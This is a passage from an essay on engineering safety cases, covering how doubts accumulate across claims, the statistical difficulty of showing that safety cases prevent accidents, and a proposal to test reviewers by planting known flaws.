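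Bloomfield and Rushby accept cautiously adding up the doubts, which gives the worst-case figure of 70%. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the assessor would need to be more than 99% sure of each claim. For a claim that rests on failure-free tests, this takes only about 60% more testing. But more testing can't remove doubt about whether the 300 staged runs were the right ones, and the calculation leaves out any hazard that nobody listed.

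The most basic objection to safety cases is that there is little evidence they prevent accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that meaningful statistics are hard to get. Suppose safety cases halved the rate of serious accidents, and researchers compared two equally large groups of companies, one with safety cases and one without. They would have to wait for about 68 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The companies would also differ in many other ways, so any difference in accident rates might not be due to safety cases.

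Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but take confirmation bias seriously. They reply to doubts about whether safety cases are effective by pointing out that nobody has answered this question for most other safety activities either. That is a good reason not to single out safety cases, but it doesn't show that they are worth producing. Researchers could learn something about their effectiveness without waiting for accidents by planting known flaws in realistic cases, such as a test that counts a collision as a pass, and measuring how many the reviewers find.
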